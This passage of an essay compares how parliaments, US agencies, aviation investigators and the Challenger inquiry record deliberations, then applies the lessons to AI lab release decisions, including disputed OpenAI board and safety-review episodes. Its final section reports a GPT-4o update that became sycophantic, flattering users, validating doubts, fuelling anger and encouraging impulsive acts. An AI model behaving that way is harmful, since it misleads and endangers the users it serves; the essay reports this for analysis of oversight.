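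Those figures show that informal bargaining grew, but not that openness caused the growth. Trilogues are much faster than three formal readings, and speed alone could explain the increase. The Ombudsman also pointed out that trilogues had replaced an even less formal system of spoken negotiations, which allowed too little democratic oversight. A trilogue at least has an agenda, a list of participants and a working document, so some of the bargaining became better documented.

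The negotiators work from a table with four columns. The first three set out the opening positions of the Commission, Parliament and the Council, line by line. The negotiators fill in the compromise text in the fourth as they go. Someone who could read successive versions would see where each side conceded, but not who persuaded whom.

The Ombudsman asked the institutions to publish the dates of trilogues, the opening positions, summary agendas and the names of the politicians responsible. She accepted that publishing the four-column tables during the talks might do harm, so she asked for their release as soon as possible after the talks ended. A negotiator may give up one point in the hope of winning another later. If the public sees the concession straight away, it may look final, and negotiators who expect that might stop making concessions.

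She did not propose a transcript of the talks. She was wary even of publishing the notes that negotiators write for their own institutions, since these often contain strategy, and publication might lead people to report back without writing anything down. She also acknowledged the fear that greater openness would tempt some negotiators to return to unrecorded methods. She answered, with more hope than argument, that she trusted the institutions' wish to win public confidence.

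### The fourth column in court

In April 2015 Emilio De Capitani, a former European Parliament official, asked Parliament for the tables from ongoing trilogues. After he narrowed his request, Parliament identified seven tables. It released five in full but blanked out the fourth column of the other two, which concerned Europol, the EU's police agency. Parliament argued that disclosure would expose its negotiators to public pressure, force them to decide too early where to give in, and make the Council's negotiators warier of sharing information. It also argued that because "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed", publishing one provisional compromise could upset all the others.

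A lab might give similar reasons for closing its release meetings. The EU General Court rejected all of Parliament's reasons in *De Capitani v Parliament* (2018). The judges held that an institution must show how disclosure would seriously undermine its decision, and that the risk must be reasonably foreseeable rather than hypothetical. Parliament had no tangible evidence of unusual public pressure or loss of trust. The judges also thought the public could understand that a draft compromise might change.

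By then the Europol law had passed and Parliament had released the missing columns, so the judges could read them. They found general rules for running the agency, remarks such as an invitation to Parliament to reconsider an amendment, and some empty boxes. They didn't think this was more sensitive than the three columns Parliament had handed over earlier.

The ruling did not open the meetings themselves, since De Capitani had asked only for documents, and it left institutions free to refuse a request in a properly justified case. The judges also noted that negotiators could talk freely before anyone entered a compromise in the table, so publishing the table would not prevent a frank exchange of views. They treated private talk as part of the reason a record was harmless, while critics of publication say it makes a record useless.

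Parliament's negotiators had to report back to their committee after each trilogue, but could choose the form. Some circulated a written statement, some reported orally, and others put a short note in the committee's newsletter. The court concluded that such reports did not make up for the secrecy of the talks. A lab that promised to publish "minutes" without saying what they had to contain could produce equally uneven records.

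Eight years later, the practice still falls short of the ruling. In *Public access to documents* (2026), a resolution from March, the European Parliament expresses serious concern that the Council refuses access to trilogue documents, including agendas, minutes and four-column tables. The Council of the EU reports that in 2025 it made all of its negotiating mandates public and published the outcome of the talks on 44 laws. These accounts can both be true, because mandates are set before a negotiation and outcomes come after it, while Parliament's complaint is mainly about the papers in between. In June 2026 De Capitani (2026) was still asking for recent trilogue papers, in a message whose title described it as the 27th such request since March 2023. A right to documents on request depends heavily on someone that persistent, so a lab's record would be more useful if the company had to publish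 it without being asked.

### An American law against private meetings

The United States tried a more direct remedy in 1976, after Vietnam and Watergate, when Congress passed the Government in the Sunshine Act, which requires many federal agencies to meet in public. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises agencies on procedure, counts about 50 agencies under the law in its guide *Government in the Sunshine Act*, including the regulators of securities, broadcasting and consumer products.

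The Government in the Sunshine Act applies when a quorum, meaning enough members to act for the agency, deliberates. The agency must normally announce such a meeting a week ahead and let the public watch, but it need not let them speak. It can close a meeting for certain reasons, such as to avoid setting off financial speculation, but Congress chose not to include a general exemption to protect candid discussion. The Freedom of Information Act, which covers documents, does protect internal deliberation.

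When an agency closes a meeting, it usually has to keep a complete verbatim transcript or a recording, and make public whatever the exemptions don't cover. For a few kinds of closed meeting, detailed minutes are enough. American law has therefore required something close to a Hansard of closed official meetings for almost fifty years.

But an agency can do a great deal of business without holding a meeting as the Act defines it.

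| Way round the meeting | Why the Act allows it | Likely equivalent in a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Members vote in writing, one after another | They never gather; a federal appeals court accepted this in 1978 | Approvals in a document or chat thread |
| Members talk one to one | Two people are usually fewer than a quorum | A call between two executives |
| Staff carry messages between members | Staff don't count towards a quorum | A chief of staff who sounds people out |
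| Members gather to hear information | The Supreme Court held in 1984 that this is not a "meeting" | A technical briefing before the formal review |

Agencies have used these methods heavily. ACUS's *Improvements in the Administration of the Government in the Sunshine Act* (1984), based on research into the Act's first years, reported that members had become reluctant to discuss some important matters in public. Some agencies had shifted decisions from group discussion to one-to-one conversations, messages passed through staff, memos and written votes. ACUS called the loss of collegial discussion one of the law's clearest results and said this loss tended to weaken the members as a group and strengthen their staff and the agency's chair.

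That side effect would matter in a lab because if the reviewers each dealt separately with the chief executive instead of arguing as a group, only the chief executive would hear all their doubts.

The Cato Institute's *How Badly Drafted Sunshine Act Hobbles Federal Agency* includes a recollection from someone who assisted a workplace-safety review commission before and after the Sunshine Act. Commissioners used to visit or phone one another to discuss a case, but after the Act they had to send their staff lawyers. The problem is worst in a three-member agency, where any two members make a quorum and so can't discuss a case privately.

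In 1995 Steven Wallman of the Securities and Exchange Commission and members of other agencies made a similar complaint, writing that the Sunshine Act chilled their willingness "to engage in open and creative discussion of issues", according to Editor & Publisher's *Revamping Of Federal Sunshine Act Halted*.

The best figures come from research for a later set of ACUS recommendations, which found that 14 of the 32 agencies surveyed handled more than three-quarters of their business by written vote. But there is no comparable figure from before 1976, and many of the votes may have been routine. The figure also doesn't show how members voted on the few questions that mattered most.

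Most of the testimony against the Act comes from officials who disliked having to obey it. Their account is credible because campaigners for open government largely agree that agencies moved business out of open meetings. The campaigners accuse agencies of undermining the spirit of the law by relying so much on methods it doesn't cover. This agreement is the best evidence that opening a meeting moves discussion out of it. It doesn't show that decisions got worse, and ACUS admitted in 1984 that nobody had an accepted way of measuring their quality.

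Some defenders of the Act, according to Government Technology's *Dodging the Sunshine*, argue that officials are the ones who need reforming and should have to deliberate in public. But the law gives courts little power to make them. A successful challenger can usually expect access to a transcript and an order against future violations, and no court has ever overturned an agency's decision because the agency broke the Act.

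In 1995, a committee convened by ACUS proposed that, for five to seven years, members of participating agencies could meet in private if they published a detailed summary within five days. In return, the agencies would stop using written votes for important matters and hold regular public meetings, where members could discuss what had happened in the private ones. ACUS closed temporarily soon afterwards, and its full assembly never considered the plan. In 2014, ACUS was still interested in seeing someone try it.

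Another difficulty with copying the Sunshine Act is that it covers only agencies headed by a group. OpenAI's chief executive can decide on a release without a meeting, so a recording rule for labs would have to cover release decisions whether or not they were made in a meeting.

### What people still have to put on record

None of these cases shows that the formal record became useless once the bargaining moved elsewhere. European negotiators may bargain in private, but they start from a position that Parliament adopted in public and finish with a text that it must vote on in public. A voter can compare the two and ask a member why she gave up a safeguard she had supported in committee. The Ombudsman argued that accountability covers the arguments representatives make for and against a law as well as the votes they cast. Representatives who bargain in private should still give those arguments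 when the deal comes back to Parliament.

Even the ways around the Sunshine Act leave some record. A member who votes in writing takes a position on a dated document, which leaves more of a record than a phone call would. In 2014, the Administrative Conference of the United States recommended that agencies publish short descriptions of what they had decided by written vote and in closed meetings, without the individual statements. Readers would then know what an agency had decided, but not why.

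A formal statement also limits what people can say later. Suppose two executives agree privately to launch a model early because a competitor is about to release one. At the recorded meeting they have to give a reason, so they say new tests have settled the safety team's concerns. Their motive isn't in the transcript, but their claim is, and a regulator can check it against the test logs. The executives are in more trouble if the claim is false than if they had said nothing, and if it's true, the public has still learned something useful about the model.

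A public record makes release decisions more accountable only if the decision has to pass through the recorded meeting and the people there have to be specific. The EU's public votes matter because a trilogue deal isn't law until Parliament and the Council pass it. A lab could hold a recorded meeting that had no power over the launch and fill the transcript with general assurances about taking safety seriously, which would make the record nearly worthless.

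### Ministers' phones

Some of the informal conversation now takes place in writing. During the pandemic, British ministers and advisers discussed policy on WhatsApp, and the public inquiry into the government's response later demanded their messages. The government went to court to block the release of some of them and lost. The inquiry has since put many on its website. One exhibit, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Matt Hancock's WhatsApp messages from CSA-CMO-Matt-PM-Dom group*, comes from a chat that, judging by its name, included the chief scientific adviser, the chief medical officer, the health secretary, the prime minister and his chief aide, Dominic Cummings. Twenty years earlier, such a group would probably have talked in a corridor and left no written record.

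Cabinet meetings have no public transcript, so these ministers were not escaping from one. Their messages show how much of government was informal anyway, not that recording had pushed discussion out of formal meetings. The same is true of the "gold command" meetings that Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's first minister, held with a small group of ministers and advisers. Cobham, in *Covid inquiry latest*, reports that the inquiry found these meetings "reduced transparency".

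The record has large gaps. The Press and Journal reported that Boris Johnson's WhatsApp messages from 31 January to 7 June 2020, a period that includes the decision to impose the first lockdown, were "unrecoverable". A lawyer for bereaved families called the loss "a remarkable and unfortunate coincidence" and wanted experts to examine the phone. Johnson denied deleting the messages. Rishi Sunak, then chancellor, could not access some of his because he had not backed them up when he changed phones, according to Civil Service World's *Sunak fails to hand over WhatsApp messages to Covid Inquiry*. The Political Quarterly recounts that officials in Scotland received an email headed "Do not destroy" about keeping records for an inquiry. Sturgeon said that she did not recall it and that she had followed the policy on records.

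Outsiders cannot tell how many of these losses were accidents. The inquiry could still use the messages that survived, and a group message is stored on several phones, so it may survive one person's loss. Messages between two people are easier to lose, and people might be most candid in them.

The European Commission had a similar dispute over text messages between its president and Pfizer, the vaccine maker. When a journalist asked for them in 2021, the Commission replied that it held no such records under its own registration rules. The General Court annulled that decision in May 2025 because the Commission had not plausibly explained why it didn't have the messages. The European Parliament says in its 2026 resolution that a text about official business counts as a document, whether or not anyone registered it. It wants officials to register only messages about the EU's policies, activities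 or decisions, and some of those messages could still stay confidential.

A lab could apply such a rule more easily than a government could. Ministers often used their own accounts and phones, whereas a company runs the chat system on which its staff do most of their work. It can keep every message about a release automatically, before anyone knows which ones will matter, and outside evaluators have begun to read some labs' internal chat. Publishing those messages, however, would probably push the frankest conversations onto personal phones. A lab could instead keep the chat for investigators and publish only the formal record. It could also require anyone who changes position because of a private conversation to say so at the recorded meeting and give the reason. An investigator with the chat logs could catch some people who broke this requirement, though not reliably.

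## How drug, nuclear and aviation safety bodies record their deliberations

Cockpit microphones in airliners record everything the pilots say for investigators, who publish only part of the record and never release the audio. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration has outside experts debate in public, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes its members' signed reasons for their votes. Both agencies handle technical risks and companies' secrets, so their work is closer to a lab's release meeting than the work of a parliament or central bank.

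| | What goes on record | Who can see it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug advisory committees | Everything said in open session | Anyone | Live, with a transcript later |
| Nuclear commissioners | Each commissioner's vote and written comments | Anyone, except for votes on new rules | Usually soon after the decision |
| Cockpit voice recorders | All speech in the cockpit | Investigators; the public gets parts of a transcript | Only after an accident or incident, often months later |

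### Drug advisers who debate in public

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a medicine. In a difficult case it can consult an advisory committee, made up mostly of outside doctors and scientists. The company and the FDA's staff present their evidence, members of the public can speak, and the committee discusses the FDA's questions in public and usually votes. The FDA publishes the briefing papers and a transcript. It can close part of a meeting to protect trade secrets, so a company can keep a manufacturing method private while experts openly debate whether its drug works.

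The transcripts have also shown how small rules affect a discussion. In 2007 the FDA began having members vote simultaneously instead of in turn. Unanimous votes became rarer, mostly because members discussed the evidence differently beforehand.

The committee only advises, and FDA officials then decide in private. C. Joseph Ross Daval of Harvard Medical School and colleagues studied 409 committee meetings from 2010 to 2021 and found that the FDA's actions matched the committees' votes 88% of the time (Wonder 2023, *Association of Advisory Committee votes with US FDA*). The agency followed favourable votes more often than unfavourable ones (Craven 2023, *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says*). An earlier study, which Fierce Biotech covered in *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds*, suggested that the FDA was usually stricter than the committee when they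 disagreed. The findings may differ because the studies counted different kinds of vote.

The public can see when the FDA overrules its advisory committees. In November 2020 a committee considered aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen. Ten members said it was not reasonable to treat the one favourable trial as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug the following June, and three members resigned. The public had a complete transcript of the committee's advice, but a congressional investigation later found that FDA staff had worked unusually closely with Biogen and had failed to document some of their contacts.

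The FDA also decides whether to consult an advisory committee, and it has been doing so less often. Craven (2022) reported in *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* that the share of newly approved drugs a committee had reviewed fell from 59% to 6% a year between 2011 and 2021. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then the FDA's head of drug evaluation, said the agency "would like to get away" from panels on individual drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. He thought them redundant. Days later he denied saying that the FDA would abandon them, BioSpace reported in *FDA Flip-Flops on Scrapping Adcomms*.

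The FDA went against three of the seven advisory committees that met in 2025 (43%), compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024. These figures come from the investment bank Jefferies and are reported in *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* (McKenzie, 2026). Seven is too few to show a trend in how often the agency disagrees, but the number of meetings clearly fell. No drug committee met for nine months after July 2025, and BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’* describes the return as limited.

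A government spokesman said that industry found the FDA's public advisory meetings costly and slow. Yet several companies had publicly asked for a meeting, and at least three said the FDA had told them to prepare for one and then decided against it, according to *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*. The agency has relied more on "expert panels", which resemble advisory committees. Daval and a colleague argued that these panels may break the law on advisory committees, as Craven (2026) reported in *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements*.

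FDA advisory committees were voting again by the summer of 2026. In July, one narrowly backed wider use of four peptides despite thin evidence that they were safe or useful (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). The committee gave this advice even though the debate was public, so openness didn't guarantee good advice. In September, the FDA (2026) began a national search for new committee members, which suggests that it intends to keep the committees in some form.

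The FDA's experience shows that a promise to publish transcripts does not by itself require any meetings to be held. A lab could stop convening its safety committee without breaking a promise to publish every word of the committee's meetings.

### Letters that explain a refusal

The FDA began publishing more of its reasons while holding fewer public debates. When it turns down a drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter" listing what is wrong with the application. In July 2025 the FDA posted more than 200 of these letters, from 2020 to 2024. It called this "radical transparency", but the letters all concerned products it later approved, and most were already public, as Wicks and Butler (2025) pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy*.

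The next batch, released in September, was more significant. It contained 89 previously unpublished letters about pending or withdrawn applications, and the FDA promised to publish new letters promptly. One lawyer doubted that the FDA's own disclosure rules allowed this, according to RAPS's *FDA to publish CRLs promptly as drugs are rejected*.

One reason to publish the FDA's complete response letters is that companies' announcements had left out much of their content. *FDA Publishes 200 Complete Response Letters*, from HMP Global Learning Network, cites a 2015 FDA comparison of the letters with those announcements. Companies had omitted 85% of the FDA's concerns about safety and effectiveness, and 40% of the time they didn't mention that the agency wanted a new trial.

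Labs write their own accounts of what reviewers and outside testers found, and they have similar reasons to be selective. A lab could publish the equivalent of a refusal letter whenever a safety body delayed a model or sent it back for more tests, with dangerous details blacked out. Outsiders would learn about models the lab had held back, which system cards don't cover, and nobody would have to record a meeting.

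### Nuclear commissioners who sign their reasons

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, has five commissioners nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. They do much of their business by written vote, one of the alternatives to an open meeting that the Sunshine Act allows. On each question, a commissioner ticks a box, attaches comments of any length and signs. The NRC has published these votes and comments for decades, and its index of *Commission Voting Records* goes back to 1997.

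A decision from early 2026 shows how much a reader can learn this way. In February the NRC staff proposed the largest change to reactor inspections since the current system began in 2000. Together with changes already approved, *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) would cut inspection hours by 38%. The staff argued that plants had become safer, citing, for example, a fall of about 60% over 25 years in the yearly number of "precursors", faults or events that could have led to a serious accident.

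The commissioners disagreed with the staff, and with one another, about two kinds of inspection.

In one type of nuclear plant inspection, a visiting team checks whether the plant finds and fixes its own faults. Commission staff wanted to abolish it and leave the work to inspectors stationed at the plant. Wright replied in *Commissioner Wright’s Comments on SECY-26-0014* that this would lose "a fresh perspective". Three colleagues also wrote in favour of keeping a smaller team that would visit every three years, and the Commission adopted that.

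The other inspection covers engineering, such as design changes and ageing equipment. The staff wanted to shorten it but keep it annual. Chairman Ho Nieh wanted it every three years because inspectors could sample engineering work during other visits, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Wright agreed with Nieh. Weaver wanted to try the staff's version for two years before moving to an inspection every three years, according to *Commissioner Weaver’s Comments on SECY-26-0014*.

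In *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, Marzano (2026) wanted to keep the annual visits. He argued that these inspections should not be judged by how serious their findings are, because they are meant to find out how close equipment is to failing and so mostly turn up minor problems. In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Crowell also wanted annual visits, at least until a thorough review. He recalled that the 1979 Three Mile Island accident had shown the NRC was so busy licensing new plants that it neglected the ones already running.

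The Commission chose inspections every three years. Its decision, NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), is dated 25 March and does not attach names to any of its points. The package of votes, NRC's *VR-SECY-26-0014* (2026), came out the next day. If a reactor now fails because of a flaw that an annual inspection would probably have caught, anyone can look up in the votes who wanted to keep the annual inspection and why.

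These sheets also have gaps that a transcript might fill. Wright, Weaver, Crowell and Marzano all ticked "approved", so a reader who looked only at the boxes would think they agreed. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2026) shows that three commissioners ticked both "approved" and "disapproved" in an earlier vote on inspections. Only Nieh and Wright initially wanted to move engineering inspections to every three years immediately, so at least one other commissioner presumably changed position, most likely Weaver, whose view was closest. Commissioners settle the final wording by circulating drafts of the decision, and the votes don't show what they said or traded at that stage.

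The staff's proposal also came with a formal objection from within the staff, which the NRC kept in a non-public attachment. Commissioner Crowell's published comments, however, describe a "staff differing view", apparently the same objection, which warned that the combined changes could let problems go unaddressed until they became more serious. The comments therefore made an employee's argument public without naming the employee. A lab could protect its engineers in the same way, provided that someone senior agreed with them and was willing to sign a public statement.

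Commissioners can do this because the chairman doesn't employ them. By law, the president can remove them only for cause (Greenwald 2026, *Safeguarding Public Trust*). In practice, that protection is weaker. President Trump dismissed commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025, without cause according to Hanson. Crowell and Marzano nonetheless kept signing their objections.

The NRC also publishes transcripts of its open meetings, but they are often much less informative than the vote sheets. In April 2026 the commissioners met by telephone to confirm the written votes they had already cast on adopting three rules. The secretary read a summary of each rule, and all five commissioners said "aye". Nieh asked for comments, and NRC's *Affirmation Session* (2026) records a pause. At a similar session in August, Marzano said "aye" to an order about a uranium enrichment plant and then explained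 that he could not support it.

### How the nuclear votes became less public

Publishing signed reasons works only for decisions that come to a vote, and only while the agency is free to publish them. An executive order of February 2025 put the NRC's rules under White House review. As a result, Greenwald notes, the public can no longer see how commissioners vote on draft or final rules. *How the NRC lost its independence* quotes Stephen Burns, a former NRC chairman, telling E&E News that the review had "led to less transparency in NRC's process".

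After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, the NRC's staff drafted a rule on preparing for extreme events. In 2019 three commissioners rejected large parts of it, over dissents by Burns and Jeff Baran, as Morgan Lewis described in *Commissioners Disagree on Final Rulemaking in Response to Fukushima Accident* (2019). The votes were public, so readers could find out who had weakened the rule. If the commissioners split over a similar rule today, their votes would stay private.

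Other decisions remain public, but sometimes a commissioner has to request publication. In June 2026 the NRC was deciding who should pay for emergency stocks of potassium iodide, a tablet that protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine. In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0062*, Crowell used his vote to ask the NRC to publish all the votes, because he thought the executive order didn't apply.

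The NRC has also decided that most future changes to its inspection programme will no longer count as policy. Staff will inform the commissioners of these changes instead of asking them to vote, sometimes in notes that the NRC doesn't always release, according to Morgan Lewis. The public will therefore have fewer signed reasons to read, even though the NRC won't have broken any rule about publishing votes. A lab could likewise avoid publishing its deliberations on a release by classing it as a minor update.

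### Pilots whose words stay sealed

An airliner's cockpit voice recorder runs throughout the flight, so pilots can't choose which conversations it records. It records over its oldest audio. After an accident or serious incident, the recorder goes to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates the causes but can't punish anyone.

Federal law forbids the NTSB to release any cockpit audio. It must publish the parts of a transcript it considers relevant, either at a public hearing or, if there is none, when it releases most of its other factual reports. In a lawsuit, a judge can allow the parties to use more if they couldn't otherwise get a fair trial, but must keep that material from the public. The aviation regulator, a separate agency, doesn't use an airline's cockpit recordings to fine pilots or take away their licences.

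These rules are part of a bargain with the crews. Pilots accept a microphone at work all day, and in return nobody broadcasts their last words or searches the tape for misconduct. The fear is that pilots who expected publication would say less to one another, which is dangerous in a cockpit. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how much the secrecy affects what pilots say. Lab executives who dislike being recorded can also discuss a launch outside the meeting, whereas pilots have to talk in the cockpit to fly the plane.

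Investigators learn a great deal from exact words. In January 1982 an Air Florida jet took off from Washington in snow. An iced-up sensor made its engines seem more powerful than they were. The first officer noticed the readings and said, "That's not right." The captain told him it was. The first officer disagreed again, then added, "maybe it is." The plane hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac, and 78 people died. The transcript shows a junior officer raising the right concern and then backing down. Cases like this helped persuade airlines to train first officers to object plainly and captains to listen.

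In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet soon after take-off. The crew landed safely, but nobody switched off the cockpit voice recorder in time, and its two-hour loop recorded over the emergency. Congress ordered a move to 25-hour recorders later that year. A lab that made sealed recordings of its meetings would need to keep them for years.

### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The evening before, engineers had argued against the launch in a conference call that nobody recorded.

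The call linked NASA managers in Alabama and Florida with Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made the shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the boosters. Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, two Thiokol engineers, feared that the rings would be too stiff to seal in the freezing weather forecast for the morning. Thiokol recommended waiting until the joints were at least as warm as on the coldest previous launch, 53°F (12°C).

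NASA's managers objected strongly. One was "appalled". Another, Lawrence Mulloy, asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and Thompson argued their case again, without success. A senior executive, Jerald Mason, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided, without polling the engineers, to recommend a launch. Thiokol faxed NASA a signed one-page recommendation that listed an "engineering assessment" but left out that the engineers still disagreed.

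The Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate the Challenger disaster, had to reconstruct the prelaunch teleconference from witnesses' accounts. It learned that Thiokol had first advised against launching when Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager who had been on the call in Florida, spoke up at a closed hearing. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at NASA's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. The officials who gave the final approval to launch had never heard about the engineers' objections.

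A recording of the call would have spared the commission much of this work, and Mulloy and his critics could have argued over his words instead of people's memories of them. It would also have kept McDonald and Boisjoly, whose careers at Thiokol suffered after they testified, from being the main source of the bad news. But Thiokol muted its line for the half-hour in which it changed its mind, so only a microphone in the room in Utah would have recorded that discussion.

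A recording would not have warned the officials in charge of the Challenger launch, because nobody would have played it to them overnight. People who knew they were being taped might have applied less pressure, or applied it in a private call instead. The launch would have been more likely to be stopped if NASA had been required to give whoever made the final decision a signed statement from each engineer. Each engineer would need to sign separately because Thiokol's fax, which one manager signed for the whole company, left out the disagreement.

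### Choosing between talk, signatures and a sealed tape

Of these approaches, only a public debate before the decision lets an outsider correct a mistake in time to affect it. Public debate suits people like the FDA's advisers, who have jobs elsewhere and aren't bargaining over anything. A lab could ask outside experts to debate its test results in public and close the session when they need to discuss the details of a weapon.

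Signed statements of reasons suit decision-makers, who can take their time, get legal advice, leave things out and face no follow-up questions as they write. But an executive who signs "I have read the objection about the cybersecurity tests and I think the risk is acceptable because..." can't later claim not to have known about the objection.

A sealed recording suits frank technical discussion, where publication would do the most damage. It is much better for learning than for assigning blame, because pilots accept cockpit recordings partly on the understanding that nobody will use them as grounds for punishment. Engineers at AI labs might reasonably want the same promise, but extending it to the executives who overrule them would remove one of the consequences that accountability requires.

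Harm from an AI model can be much harder to spot than a plane crash, so a law for labs would have to name other triggers for opening a meeting's recording, such as a serious security breach, a whistleblower's complaint or a regulator's random choice of a few meetings a year. Someone other than the company would also have to hold the recording by then, as the NTSB holds the cockpit recorder after a crash.

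## What disclosed records show about AI release and safety decisions

No AI lab appears to keep sealed recordings of its release meetings. But lawsuits, former directors, reporters, outside evaluators and the labs themselves have made parts of some internal arguments public.

| Case | What people heard first | What they learned later | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additions to GPT-4, winter 2022 | A safety board had approved all three | It had approved one | A director asked for proof |
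| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Almost nothing, as OpenAI thought the change minor | Some expert testers had found the model slightly off | OpenAI's own account, then press interviews |
| Anthropic's research speed, August 2026 | AI had not yet doubled it | Anthropic thought it plausible that AI had | An outside evaluator read the private text |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | Headlines about a paused release | Training would start later | The chief executive's essay |
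| OpenAI's dismissals, October 2026 | Three researchers had allegedly shared secrets | They denied it and said colleagues were now afraid | An open letter |

### The safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor at the time, had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review important new models for serious risks before release. In winter 2022, OpenAI's board of directors was considering three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4, its next big model. According to Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Sam Altman, Altman told the directors that the Deployment Safety Board had approved all three. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one.

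Around the same time, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without the safety board's approval. Hagey writes that the independent directors found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting in which nobody had mentioned the test. When The New York Times asked in 2024, Microsoft first said the test had not used OpenAI's models, but later confirmed that it had. Toner said on a podcast that year that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes.

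A transcript of the directors' meeting would have preserved Altman's claim about the approvals, but a reader would also have needed the safety board's list of approvals to see that the claim was wrong. If the directors had routinely received that list, it alone would have shown them the error, and it would have been far easier to produce than a transcript. The transcript would have been more useful afterwards, when people disagreed about what Altman had told the board.

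The Indian test is a harder case for a Hansard, because six hours of transcript would have contained nothing about it, and few readers notice what a meeting has left out. The transcript could have shown that the executives had not mentioned the test, but only to someone who already knew about it.

The delay before publication matters too. Under the Federal Reserve's five-year rule, the transcript of that winter's meeting would appear in late 2027 or early 2028, more than two years after OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT.

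### Sworn testimony in the Musk case

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued the company and Altman in 2024, arguing that they had betrayed its founding purpose as a nonprofit. The case was mostly about money and promises, but it produced sworn testimony about safety reviews. Zico Kolter testified that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the Deployment Safety Board. Hagey's book identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI launched in November 2023. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, whose account did not match Altman's. She then made sure that the safety board reviewed the model. She testified that Altman had not told her the truth.

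A transcript of the safety board's meetings would not have captured Altman and Murati's private conversation about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed formal review. The review went ahead as usual because Murati checked what Altman had told her. If she had believed him, the public record would have had no entry for the model, and a reader could have spotted the omission only by comparing the list of reviews with the list of launches. A lab could guard against this by requiring anyone who exempts a model from review to sign a statement giving the reason.

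Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, testified that in 2023 he wrote a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. It was perhaps the most serious internal complaint in the company's history, and he sent it as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. He probably would not have made the same accusations at a meeting with a stenographer present.

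Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's team on readiness for advanced AI, testified about the Indian test. She did not think the model had posed a great danger, but she thought the company needed to set strong precedents while the stakes were low.

OpenAI has disputed claims that it neglected safety. It called Musk's suit a baseless attempt to hold back a competitor. It answers the former directors' complaints by citing a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which it commissioned after the board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, in March 2024. According to that summary, WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety or security.

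Musk lost in May 2026 because the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted that finding. So the court did not rule on whether OpenAI's safety reviews had been adequate. Musk said he would appeal.

The testimony is a verbatim record with named speakers, and unlike people speaking in a meeting, the witnesses faced hostile questions under oath. But they were recalling conversations from about three years earlier, and several of them had fallen out with Altman. A record made at the time would have settled some of what they disputed.

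### An update that felt slightly off

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it had become sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing with almost anything. OpenAI later said that it had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained the decision with unusual frankness in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). One cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Before the launch, the new version did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, but some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly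 off. The company released the new version despite their concerns because the test results and user feedback were good, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI's disclosure reveals much more than a system card would. Readers can see that there was a warning, what outweighed it, and that the company regrets its choice. OpenAI also changed its procedure, promising to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a matter of judgement.

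But the account uses "we" throughout and leaves out who decided, how many testers were uneasy, and whether any of them asked for a delay. It is also vague about how users showed their approval. In November 2025 Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in The New York Times that people who tried the new version were more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day. That measures commercial success as well as satisfaction, so the decision looks partly commercial.

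They also reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the model too eager to validate users and had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had written that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both could be true if the team discussed the problem in chat but left it out of the formal test results. Either way, the people who saw the problem most clearly seem to have written about it in an informal channel.

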